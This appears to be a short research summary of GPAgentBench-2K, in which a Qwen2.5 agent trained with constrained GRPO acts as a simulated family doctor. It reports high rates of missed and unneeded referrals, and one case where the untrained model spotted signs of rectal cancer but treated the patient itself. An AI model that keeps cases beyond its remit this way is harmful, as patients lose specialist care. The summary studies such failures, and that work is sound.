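*GPAgentBench-2K* (2026) applied constrained GRPO to a simulated family doctor, using a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The agent chooses tests, diagnoses and treatments, and decides when to refer a patient to a specialist. The constraints cover safety and the expense of tests. Both this agent and one trained with plain GRPO could choose only from a list of allowed actions. In one case, the untrained model found signs of rectal cancer but went on to treat the patient itself.

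Constrained GRPO made fewer safety errors of both kinds than plain GRPO, but it still missed 82.1% of necessary referrals and referred 26.1% of the patients whom a family doctor should have treated.
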